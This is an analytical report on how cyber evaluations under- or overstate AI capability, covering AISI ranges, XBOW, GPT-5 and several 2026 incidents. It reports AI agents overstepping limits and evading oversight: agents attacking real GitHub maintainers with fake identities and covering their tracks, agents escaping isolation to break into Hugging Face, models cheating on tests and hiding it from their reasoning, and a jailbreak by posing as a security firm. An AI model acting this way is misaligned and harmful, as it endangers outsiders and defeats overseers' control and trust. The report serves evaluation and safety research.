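Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The first checkpoint AISI tested was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step corporate range. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It never completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

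With so few runs, part of the difference could be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower results also favor the newer checkpoint, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

A newer checkpoint is a different model, so its higher score does not prove that AISI failed to draw out the first one's full capability. But for a release decision, the effect is much the same as missing a better prompt, because the recorded result comes from a weaker system than the one people use. The Decoder reports that the newer checkpoint also went to partners, so anyone who relied on the April results would have underestimated what those companies now had.

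A test can underestimate a model's capability because the testers didn't find a good prompt or because they only had an early checkpoint. Testers can fix a poor prompt by working longer with the same model, but they need a new test to measure a later checkpoint. To tell the two problems apart, they can run the early and later checkpoints with the same scaffold, prompt and budget.

Both problems can affect the same result. AISI wrote that the first checkpoint was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so a larger budget might have closed part of the gap. McFadyen and colleagues classed Mythos Preview as having levelled off at that budget, possibly because they used a different checkpoint or definition of levelling off.

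AISI warned that the first checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the parts of the range that consist of ordinary IT systems. Failing at one step can prevent a test from measuring a model's ability at the steps that depend on it.

An outside institute may not get access to a new version before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, the first time it had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share newer models with AISI until US authorities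 had tested them.

Access had at least partly returned by October. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirming that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement did not name all the models. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints show that results from an earlier version are a poor substitute for testing the released version.

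### What simulated targets leave out

Even with the right version and no refusals, testers have to limit what the model may attack and how. The law forbids them from breaking into systems without permission, so they mostly build their own targets. They often cut these targets off from the internet and have the model work without a human partner. Each restriction can hide an ability that an attacker would use.

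XBOW's tests show that access to a running target can matter a lot, even to a model that excels at reading code. Many vulnerabilities don't appear in the source code because they arise from a system's configuration or from interactions between individually secure parts. The Decoder reports that even on benchmarks where the flaw was purely in the code, losing access to the live system hurt performance more than losing the source code. A tester who supplied only source code, to avoid the risk of letting a model attack a running program, would therefore probably get a lower score.

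An isolated network also removes options that real attackers have. Attackers can look up how an unfamiliar program works, download a tool to exploit a known flaw, or rent a server to receive stolen data. They can also deceive people, for example with a message that persuades an employee to open a malicious file. Testers can install common tools in advance, but they can't predict every tool a model would use, and they can't measure deception on a range with no people in it.

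The Astra models succeeded on the Zero Energy range despite being isolated from the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, and it is unclear whether it could have succeeded with tools from the internet.

### How AISI's agents attacked real people

AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber tests so that they would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. In July 2026 it compared an existing range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. The agents had internet access to download the tools they needed, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

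According to AISI, its security team noticed on the morning of 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants code in software that others rely on. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

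The agent had researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. It created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

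A maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agents used internet access that AISI had given them, and none had broken out of the environment that isolated them from AISI's other systems.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none, but they had only about nine runs each, 44 in total. If a model takes no unsanctioned actions in nine runs, the 95% upper limit on the share of runs in which it would take one is 28%, so these results are weak evidence that the five models are safer.

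The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore harder to interpret, because one agent's behaviour may have encouraged another's. Capability is also harder to measure, because a run that inherits accounts from an earlier one does not start from scratch. Rule-breaking can separately inflate a score.

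According to AISI, the agents acted this way to complete their task. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed and still acted against outsiders. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction.

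AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* had warned a year earlier that more capable models are harder to evaluate safely. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

The contractor Irregular has had similar trouble. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a few cases in which models took offensive action in the real world because internet access had unintentionally become available. Irregular, unlike AISI, had not meant to provide access, so a rule about when to allow it would not have prevented these incidents. Testers also need to check what their test environment can reach.

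### How AISI plans to keep tests safe and realistic

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had completed the first phase of its security work, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most evaluations. The institute had been unable to run its riskiest tests for about two months, although de Zoete wrote that it did test GPT-6 Astra before release.

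AISI had made the three changes that it promised in August:

- It tightened the controls on internet access. Under the August plan, staff must actively justify this access instead of granting it by default, and fine-grained controls limit what an agent can reach.
- It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an out-of-scope action as it happens. In July, only general security monitoring had caught the activity, after the fact.
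- It reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The plan included checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route, which should catch prompts like the faulty ones in July.

The plan assumes that a capable model may try to go beyond what it is allowed to do. As AISI (2026) wrote in October, test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Clearer instructions should help, but later experiments suggest that testers can't rely on a model's judgment about whom it might harm.

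Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently used invalid justifications to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

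The new controls could make under-elicitation worse. A network filter may block a tool the model needs to succeed, and a monitor may mistakenly stop a legitimate attack. Testers can record the outcome of an interrupted run as unknown, as they can for a run that reached its token cap, instead of counting it as a failure. They can also log every request the filter blocks. If a failed agent's blocked requests were mostly for ordinary hacking tools, testers can supply those tools and rerun the test.

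A simulated internet could restore some of the lost realism. Testers could give the model copies of public tools and documentation, a mock version of GitHub, and simulated maintainers. AISI has used simulations to study supply-chain attacks, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned ones more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such tests can show whether a model attempts an attack, but they predict less reliably how often it would succeed, because a simulated maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one.

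Closing off the internet during tests seems worth the loss of realism, because open access exposed people who had never agreed to take part. In July, the access was meant to let agents download tools, many of which testers can supply in other ways. Closed ranges are least realistic for attacks that depend on live services or on deceiving people, so a low score on one is poor evidence that a model could not carry out those attacks.

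## Capabilities that came to light after a model's release

When someone gets a released model to do something it failed to do in testing, the test may have underestimated the model's capability. The later success shows under-elicitation only if the model and the task stayed the same and the effort changed. In most published cases the task changed too, so both results may be correct.

Published cases are also a biased sample, because people who find a new ability in a model write about it, while those who get no further than the original testers mostly don't. The cases can show that tests sometimes underestimate models and how this happens, but not how often.

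ChatGPT agent failed a light cyber range scenario 16 times before its release and solved it once afterward. OpenAI attributes the difference to the larger number of attempts. This case comes closest to a clean comparison of tests before and after release, but the tested versions may differ, because OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest version of each live model. The ability that the first test missed was also slight.

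### What OpenAI measured in GPT-5

GPT-5 is the best-documented case, partly because OpenAI's system card already contained conflicting evidence about the model. OpenAI ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. On this measure, GPT-5's main reasoning model did about as well as the older o3. ChatGPT agent did best on the college-level challenges and o3 on the professional ones.

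Pass@12 barely rises when a model becomes more reliable. By the standard formula, a model that solves an exercise in 2 of 16 runs scores 95% on it, and a model that solves it in all 16 scores 100%. GPT-5 could therefore have been far more consistent than o3 without scoring much higher.

Pattern Labs measured average success rates over repeated runs, so its test could detect whether a model solved challenges more consistently. It found that GPT-5 completed several challenges that o3 had failed and did better on the challenges both could solve. GPT-5's average success rate was 51% in evading detection, 49% in attacking simulated networks and 35% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. OpenAI published these results in the same system card in which it called the two models comparable on its own tests.

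The range results are another sign that the main model could have done better. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version, solved one light scenario in 2 of 30 unaided attempts, while the main model solved none. That alone is weak evidence, because if the two models were equally able, both successes would still go to the smaller one about a quarter of the time. But OpenAI also ran the scenarios with hints that gave the model a rough plan of attack, and the smaller model then solved the same light scenario consistently. It also became the first model to break into the simulated online retailer, the only one of the five scenarios that OpenAI rated medium rather than light. With hints, the main model solved two light scenarios, but infrequently.

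OpenAI says the likely explanation is that the main model typically ended its runs sooner. If so, it scored zero partly because it stopped early. Testers could check this by instructing the model to continue or by restarting it from where it stopped, but OpenAI does not report trying either.

### GPT-5 in XBOW's platform

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported much better results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. Both work for XBOW, which sells a platform for automated penetration testing (attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses).

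In this platform, a central coordinator directs the search, decides which leads to follow and keeps track of what the agents have found. Separate agents specialise in different kinds of vulnerability and examine the target repeatedly from different angles. They use tools that XBOW designed for language models, because models have trouble operating the browsers and other programs that human testers use. A validator then checks each exploit before XBOW reports it. GPT-5 wrote the exploits.

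XBOW had previously used a mix of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models for this. It compared the two setups on several measures:

| Measure | Sonnet and Gemini mix | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's own benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Share of the other setup's vulnerabilities found in a single run | 23% | 70% |
| Median iterations needed to write an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives when testing for unauthorised file access | 18% | 0% |

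XBOW also tried both setups on live systems. At the Black Hat security conference, it demonstrated its agent on companies that invite hackers to test them through the HackerOne service. The following week it repeated the run with GPT-5, which broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. De Moor and Ziegler note that both runs were very short compared with a full penetration test.

The "doubling" in their title fits the live run better than the benchmark, where the pass rate rose by less than half. But the live comparison rests on two runs a week apart, and companies may have changed their systems in between. XBOW's validator also accepted some false exploits for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people visit. These errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the file-access results had fewer false positives with GPT-5 and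 almost twice as many findings.

### How far XBOW's results contradict OpenAI's

XBOW compared GPT-5 with other models inside its platform, but did not test GPT-5 outside the platform, which would be necessary to measure under-elicitation. GPT-5 scored 79% inside the platform. The published figures don't show whether it would have scored 75% on the same benchmark in a plain scaffold, which would mean the platform added almost nothing, or 20%, which would mean most of its performance depended on the platform.

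De Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment, but they conclude that GPT-5 must have much more security expertise than OpenAI's tests revealed. Both can be true, because OpenAI could have accurately reported what the model did in tests that didn't reveal everything it could do. But a comparison between models inside one platform is not enough to support the conclusion about GPT-5's expertise.

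XBOW's experience with o3 offers some support. De Moor and Ziegler write that they "didn’t get much joy out of o3", whereas GPT-5 became the best model they had ever used. OpenAI had found the two models about equal. If both accounts are right, OpenAI's tests missed a large improvement that mattered in practice on XBOW's platform. However, XBOW gives no score for o3, so the exact size of the difference is unclear.

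De Moor and Ziegler suggest why the platform would particularly benefit GPT-5. Earlier reasoning models tried to work out the answer before looking at the target. De Moor and Ziegler describe an agent running DeepSeek R1 that thought for many minutes before sending any request, concluded that a particular feature was vulnerable and wrote an elaborate exploit that contained no correct address. GPT-5 explored the target as it reasoned. It also wrote long command sequences that gathered information and, depending on the result, went straight on to the next step of the attack. A platform that supplies many leads gives a model more chances to use these skills.

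The tasks also differed. XBOW mainly attacks web applications, while OpenAI's ranges required skills such as using stolen cloud credentials or setting up a hidden channel to control an isolated machine. GPT-5 may simply have improved more at web attacks. The measures differed too. XBOW reported how much GPT-5 found in a single run, while OpenAI's pass@12 barely reflected consistency. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run GPT-5 and o3 on the same tasks in both OpenAI's scaffold and XBOW's platform, and report single-run success rates.

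XBOW also has a commercial reason to say that its platform "unleashed" the model. Pattern Labs, which had no such product to promote, also found GPT-5 better than o3, so the improvement between models is more credible than XBOW's explanation for it.

Lack of time is not a good explanation for what OpenAI missed, since METR had three weeks with the model before release and XBOW published its results within eight days of the release. XBOW was fast because it had already built its tools, validators and benchmark, and only had to swap in the new model. A developer that gave such a firm early access could probably get the same results before release, even on a short schedule.

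The results also bear on the release decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines High cyber capability as the ability to remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real attacks. OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 card that GPT-5 did not enable such discovery and exploitation, but an agent that breaks into live company systems by itself seems to do both.

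However, XBOW's agent had also broken into live systems with the older models, about half as many in the same time. Either those models had already met the definition when combined with XBOW's platform, or the definition covers only what a model can do without such a platform. An attacker has no reason to care about this distinction. XBOW's results therefore cast more doubt on OpenAI's broad conclusion about GPT-5 than on any of its scores.

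### Claude Opus 4.6 and what Anthropic already knew

Outsiders also made discoveries with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but Anthropic had seen much of the ability behind them before it released the model. According to Fortune (2026), the company's Frontier Red Team reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software during testing. The team told the model to look for security flaws in chosen programs and let it decide how.

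Anthropic also acknowledged in its system card for Opus 4.6 that the model scored too high on the company's cyber tests for them to measure further progress. With so few failures, Anthropic had little basis for inferring a limit on the model's capability, as OpenAI had done from GPT-5's failures. Later successes therefore did not contradict Anthropic's assessment in the same way.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published a month after the release of Opus 4.6, reports that the model found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

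Firefox was a new target for an ability that Anthropic had already reported. The number of flaws a model finds depends heavily on how much code it searches and how many flaws that code contains, so finding 22 flaws in Firefox does not show more skill than finding 500 elsewhere. The Firefox result would show under-elicitation only if an earlier test had searched the same version of Firefox and found far fewer flaws.

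Exploiting a flaw is a separate skill from finding it. *Observing Claude Opus 4.6 Converge on Browser Exploit Techniques Across Independent Research* (Oh, 2026) discusses a March 2026 Anthropic case study in which Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit for a flaw in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It was the first time Anthropic had seen a model write a successful browser exploit with little human help. The exploit worked on a stripped-down version of the engine, so it was not a complete attack on the browser people use.

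The independent researcher Oh, who uses Opus 4.6 as his main tool for finding vulnerabilities, compared the case study with his own work and saw the model arrive at similar techniques. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's result depended on something only its staff could do. It also suggests that a skilled outsider could reach the developer's level soon after release. Neither account includes a failed earlier attempt at the same exploit, so they cannot show that testers had missed the ability.

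### A week of human help with a Chrome exploit

With human guidance, a model can achieve far more than it does in an automated test, though its own contribution is harder to judge. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* describes how one of the security company's researchers used Claude Opus to write an exploit for the version of Chrome built into the chat program Discord. That version was nine major releases out of date. The work took a week, 2.3 billion tokens, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's time.

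The token count is 23 times AISI's limit for a run on The Last Ones and 46 times its limit for a CTF. If the work had progressed evenly, a test capped at 50 million tokens would have ended with about 2% of it done. Claude used many of the tokens on failed attempts. Hacktron reports that Claude tried 27 approaches that failed, across 22 sessions, before it found a combination that worked.

The researcher's 20 hours were probably as important as the tokens. He repeatedly got the model out of dead ends and eventually took over choosing which flaw to pursue. Automated tests measure what a model does without such help, so the result supports the claim that they understate what an expert can do with a model. It doesn't show that Claude could have written the exploit alone with 2.3 billion tokens.

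In the same project, Claude could not work out how to exploit one of the flaws, even though the researcher already knew how and was available to help. This failure is unusually informative because the researcher knew that the task was possible, whereas a failed run in an ordinary test may mean that the task was impossible or the tools were missing. Even a week of skilled attention didn't bring out every ability that the researcher was looking for.

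In Calif's *MAD Bugs*, a person also shared the work with a model, directing Claude with more than 40 prompts. Claude turned a published description of a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system into an exploit that gave complete control of a machine over the network. It had to solve six separate problems, including setting up a test machine on which the flaw was reachable. Calif adds that FreeBSD lacked some protections found on modern Linux systems that would have made the attack harder.

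Both projects began with publicly known flaws in targets with weaker defences than current ones. Many criminals work in a similar way, because many organisations are slow to install updates. The projects provide less evidence about attacks on fully updated systems, which may be what a developer means by "hardened" targets when it concludes that a model cannot attack them.

### Whether older models could find what Mythos Preview found

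When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found serious flaws that people had missed for years. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. Some security researchers then claimed that smaller or older models could find the same flaws. If they were right, earlier tests had missed an ability that was already widely available, including in models that anyone can download.

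The main reply was that the researchers had shown the smaller models the relevant code. Mythos Preview had much less help. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, Anthropic ran the model in Claude Code, its standard coding agent, with a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model then read the source code, formed hypotheses and tested them on a running copy of the program without human help.

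Choosing which code to examine can take most of the effort of finding a fault. In Heelan's experiment, o3's success rate fell from 8% to 1% when he gave it about four times as much code. Showing a model only the faulty function also hides false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which one is faulty, and a small model recognises the fault 80% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of sound functions. The model would look excellent if tested on the faulty function alone, but on the whole program it would produce about 500 false alarms and, at best, one correct report.

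The reply does not disprove the claim, though. A scaffold could show a cheap model every function, then use a program or a more capable model to check each possible flaw it reports. For memory errors this check can be automatic, because the software can test whether an input causes the error. If 500 checks cost little, a small model might find the flaw. The claim is therefore plausible as a prediction about what attackers could build around small models, but it remains unproven until someone builds such a system and runs it on whole programs without knowing where the flaws are.

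Outsiders also had few flaws to work with. Anthropic wrote that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so it could not publish their details. Anyone repeating the work had to use the rest, whose locations were public by then. That makes it hard to avoid helping the smaller model, if only by choosing the right program. In a fairer test, someone who knows the locations of flaws that Anthropic has not yet disclosed would run the model without telling it where they are.

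Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* offers a better comparison between an older model, GPT-5.5, and a newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its FrontierCyber benchmark uses current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws, and neither model was told where to look. GPT-5.6 Sol found several unknown vulnerabilities in widely used systems. GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them, and Irregular concluded that the ability was "already present in the prior generation".

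According to OpenAI's published counts, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Much of the ability behind the newer model's discoveries was already present in the older model, but it took a suitable test to reveal it. A reader who saw only those discoveries could easily have credited them to progress between the models. Irregular also reported the success rate in whichever scaffold worked best, which makes it less likely that a poor scaffold held either model back.

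One of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes depended on when the run took place. The model had to escape from a sandbox for running code. In the sandbox developers' public repository, it found a fix they had made 55 minutes before the test began. It inferred that the installed version still had the security flaw, and had a working attack within five hours of the fix. The developers released the fixed version four days later. If the run had started an hour earlier, the fix would not have been there at the start, and the same model might have failed.

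### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Evidence from real attacks usually comes from the companies whose models the attackers use. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got around Claude's refusals by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

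Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. This estimate gives little indication of how difficult each part of the work was. Scanning a network may take thousands of steps that need little judgment, while choosing a target or deciding which stolen data matter may take one step that the model would get wrong. The attackers had built a framework around Claude that passed work between agents and connected them to ordinary hacking tools.

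Some security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would let others recognise the same attackers and check the claims. Outsiders also couldn't verify the estimate of Claude's share of the work. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which is a reason to doubt that the campaign was almost fully automatic.

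Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, it is weak evidence of under-elicitation, because there was no earlier test in which the same model failed with the same framework, human operators and targets. The campaign does confirm that real attackers build scaffolds, get around refusals and supply human judgment where the model lacks it, none of which would be part of a test of an unaided model with safeguards on.

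### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI said in its system card that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Two days later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used flaws in OpenAI's internal systems to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then looked for answers to the test on other companies' systems. They used exposed login details and previously unknown flaws to gain control of Hugging Face servers and obtain some private data.

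The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Three differences make it unfair to compare the attack with the system card, which it seems to contradict. The most important is that the main attacker was a different model, which the system card did not assess. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that it had not intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, reproducing one exploit and copying some private test data to a public page.

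The targets were also different. To decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached Critical, the level above High, OpenAI had it search for flaws in widely used and well-protected software, including browsers. The model found real memory errors and turned some into partial exploits, but produced no complete attack. At Hugging Face, the agents attacked a company's online service and had valid login details that users had left exposed on the internet. Many real break-ins start with exposed login details, which a test confined to hardened software does not cover.

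Finally, the agents pooled their work. OpenAI judges that this took them well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. Suppose, for example, that an attack needs four discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. A single agent has a 1 in 100 million chance of making all four. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them makes all four is about 1 in 140,000. If they share every discovery, the group needs to make each one only once, and its chance of making all four is more than 99%.

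Real agents were less efficient than this. They sometimes obstructed one another, and agents running the same model are likely to miss the same things. But the calculation shows why a group can succeed at an attack that its members would almost never complete alone, and why more separate runs are a poor substitute for testing the group.

The agents also worked for a long time and with very high reasoning effort. For the system card, OpenAI had measured ExploitGym scores with time limits of two and six hours. In the incident, some agents carried on for days after getting what they took to be the correct answer. The agents had re-established their message board by 8 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring detected them on 19 July. Outside testers may not get that long. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios (*AI's alarming new skill*) that the usual period for testing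 a model before release had shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days.

Some of OpenAI's tests for the system card, however, were long and elaborate. Its search for browser flaws used a scaffold that could follow many lines of investigation in parallel, and GPT-5.6 Sol kept some of these campaigns going for several days. OpenAI had not tested attacks on a whole organisation in this way.

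### What earlier tests had shown of the same abilities

*OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues that the attack should not have surprised anyone who had followed existing cyber tests. Exploit benchmarks had shown that leading models could turn flaws into working attacks. FrontierCyber had shown that they could find unknown flaws in real products, and AISI's ranges had shown that they could combine many steps to take over a network. Epoch AI concedes that the exact course of events would have been hard to predict.

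Results from single agents support this. OpenAI reports that in AISI's pre-release test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the range The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. On a second range, Doing Life, which has antivirus software on every machine, GPT-5.6 Sol never finished but reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. The model also solved 96.7% of OpenAI's own capture-the-flag challenges, which had become too easy to be useful.

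Epoch AI published its argument the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so hindsight may have influenced which earlier results seemed important. But the results predate the disclosure, and each test had shown part of the ability, which weakens the claim that tests had missed it completely. Nobody had measured whether a group of agents could combine those parts, starting outside a real company and finding their own way in.

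OpenAI had also seen warning signs without recognising them. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board in late May. The leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not know how much the agents were communicating. As with o3's overlooked success in Heelan's logs, the evidence existed before anyone understood it, and more testing would not have fixed that.

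The break-in does not show that the models' ExploitGym scores were too low, either. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they could not solve these tasks as intended. Breaking into a company to look for the answers is a different ability from producing the intended exploits, so the attack does not show whether more effort would have produced them.

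No fair comparison between single agents and the group exists. In a fair test, the internal model would attack a copy of the same systems, first as isolated agents and then as agents that share their findings, with the same total number of tokens. If the group did much better, tests with single agents would have underestimated what the model can do when an attacker runs many copies. The public accounts support the idea that sharing findings helps, but they don't separate its effect from the effects of a different model, more reasoning and an easier way into the systems.

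### How strongly each case supports under-elicitation

The grades below reflect how well each case shows that the same model could do more than testers had measured, not how dangerous the later discovery was.

| Case | Assessment before release, or closest earlier test | Later result | What changed | Support for under-elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent on one light range scenario | No success in 16 attempts | One success in 30 | More attempts, possibly a newer version | Strong, but the missed ability was slight |
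| GPT-5 in XBOW's platform | About equal to o3 on CTFs; no range solved unaided | 79% on XBOW's benchmark, compared with 55% for older models; nearly twice as many live targets | Platform, tasks and measure of success | Moderate; no comparison with GPT-5 outside the platform |
| Hugging Face attack | GPT-5.6 Sol produced no complete attack on hardened software | A group of agents broke into a real company | Main model, target, number of agents and reasoning effort | Weak to moderate for tests of single agents; weak for GPT-5.6 Sol itself |
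| Claude Opus and the Chrome exploit | No matching test | Working exploit after a week | 2.3 billion tokens and 20 hours of human help | Weak, because no earlier failure exists for comparison |
| Small or older models and Mythos Preview's flaws | Nobody had credited them with finding these flaws | Claims that they could recognise them | Researchers showed them the relevant code | Weak until someone repeats it on whole programs |
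| GTG-1002 | No matching test | A few successful break-ins | Human operators, a custom framework and real targets | Weak; outsiders could not check the account |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Firefox | More than 500 unknown flaws found in other software | 22 flaws found in two weeks | A new target | Very weak; Anthropic had already reported the ability |

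## How the same tests can overstate capability

Some scores are already too high, so adding a margin to every score to correct for under-elicitation would be a mistake. A model may get credit without carrying out the intended attack, or the target may be easier than a real one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, notes that training on test data can inflate cyber benchmark scores and that poor elicitation can lower them.

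### Rule-breaking in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often five models cheated in its cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. All five models tried to cheat, although AISI had not prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each model tried: 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

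Some models searched the internet for solutions or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Others attacked systems outside the test, including the one they were running on. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

AISI found these runs by having a language model read the full record of each run's reasoning and actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may still miss some cases.

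Simpler checks, such as asking the models about their cheating or reading their reasoning, would have missed many cases. When asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

The rates count attempts, many of which failed, so it would be wrong to subtract 14% from GPT-5.4's score. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and knows of no successful cheating in those results. When CAISI searched its own logs in 2025, it similarly found that cheating attempts were much more common than successes, which were relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Every model tried to guess a flag on Cybench at least once, but none guessed correctly.

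This kind of review takes time, and AISI warns that pressure to test quickly could make it hard for outside evaluators to do the necessary checks. A short test's score can therefore be too low because the model had too few attempts, or too high because nobody had time to read the transcripts.

### When a shortcut shows attacking ability

When a model takes a forbidden shortcut, its score on the intended task is invalid, but the shortcut can still reveal an ability that matters to an attacker. Whether it does depends largely on whether the same shortcut would work against a real target.

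In three of the Cybench runs that CAISI examined, GPT-5 found a solution online instead of solving the exercise. A company's network has no published answer to copy, so these runs show only that the model can search the web.

CAISI found a less clear-cut case in CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known flaws. GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially written request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but instead it flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server was down, so it recorded a success. That score wrongly credits GPT-4o with exploiting the flaw, although the flood would have worked for an attacker who wanted the server offline. It is also weak evidence of skill, since flooding a server is an old and simple method.

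AISI observed a more serious attempt during a task that it had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Although the model failed the task, an assessment of its risk should still include the attempt. The same applies to AISI's July 2026 incident, in which agents attacked people outside the test.

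Testers can keep both kinds of evidence by scoring the intended task strictly and separately recording what each shortcut required. OpenAI does the first on ExploitGym, where a run now counts as a success only if the model obtains the flag and a separate agent confirms that the model exploited the intended flaw.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

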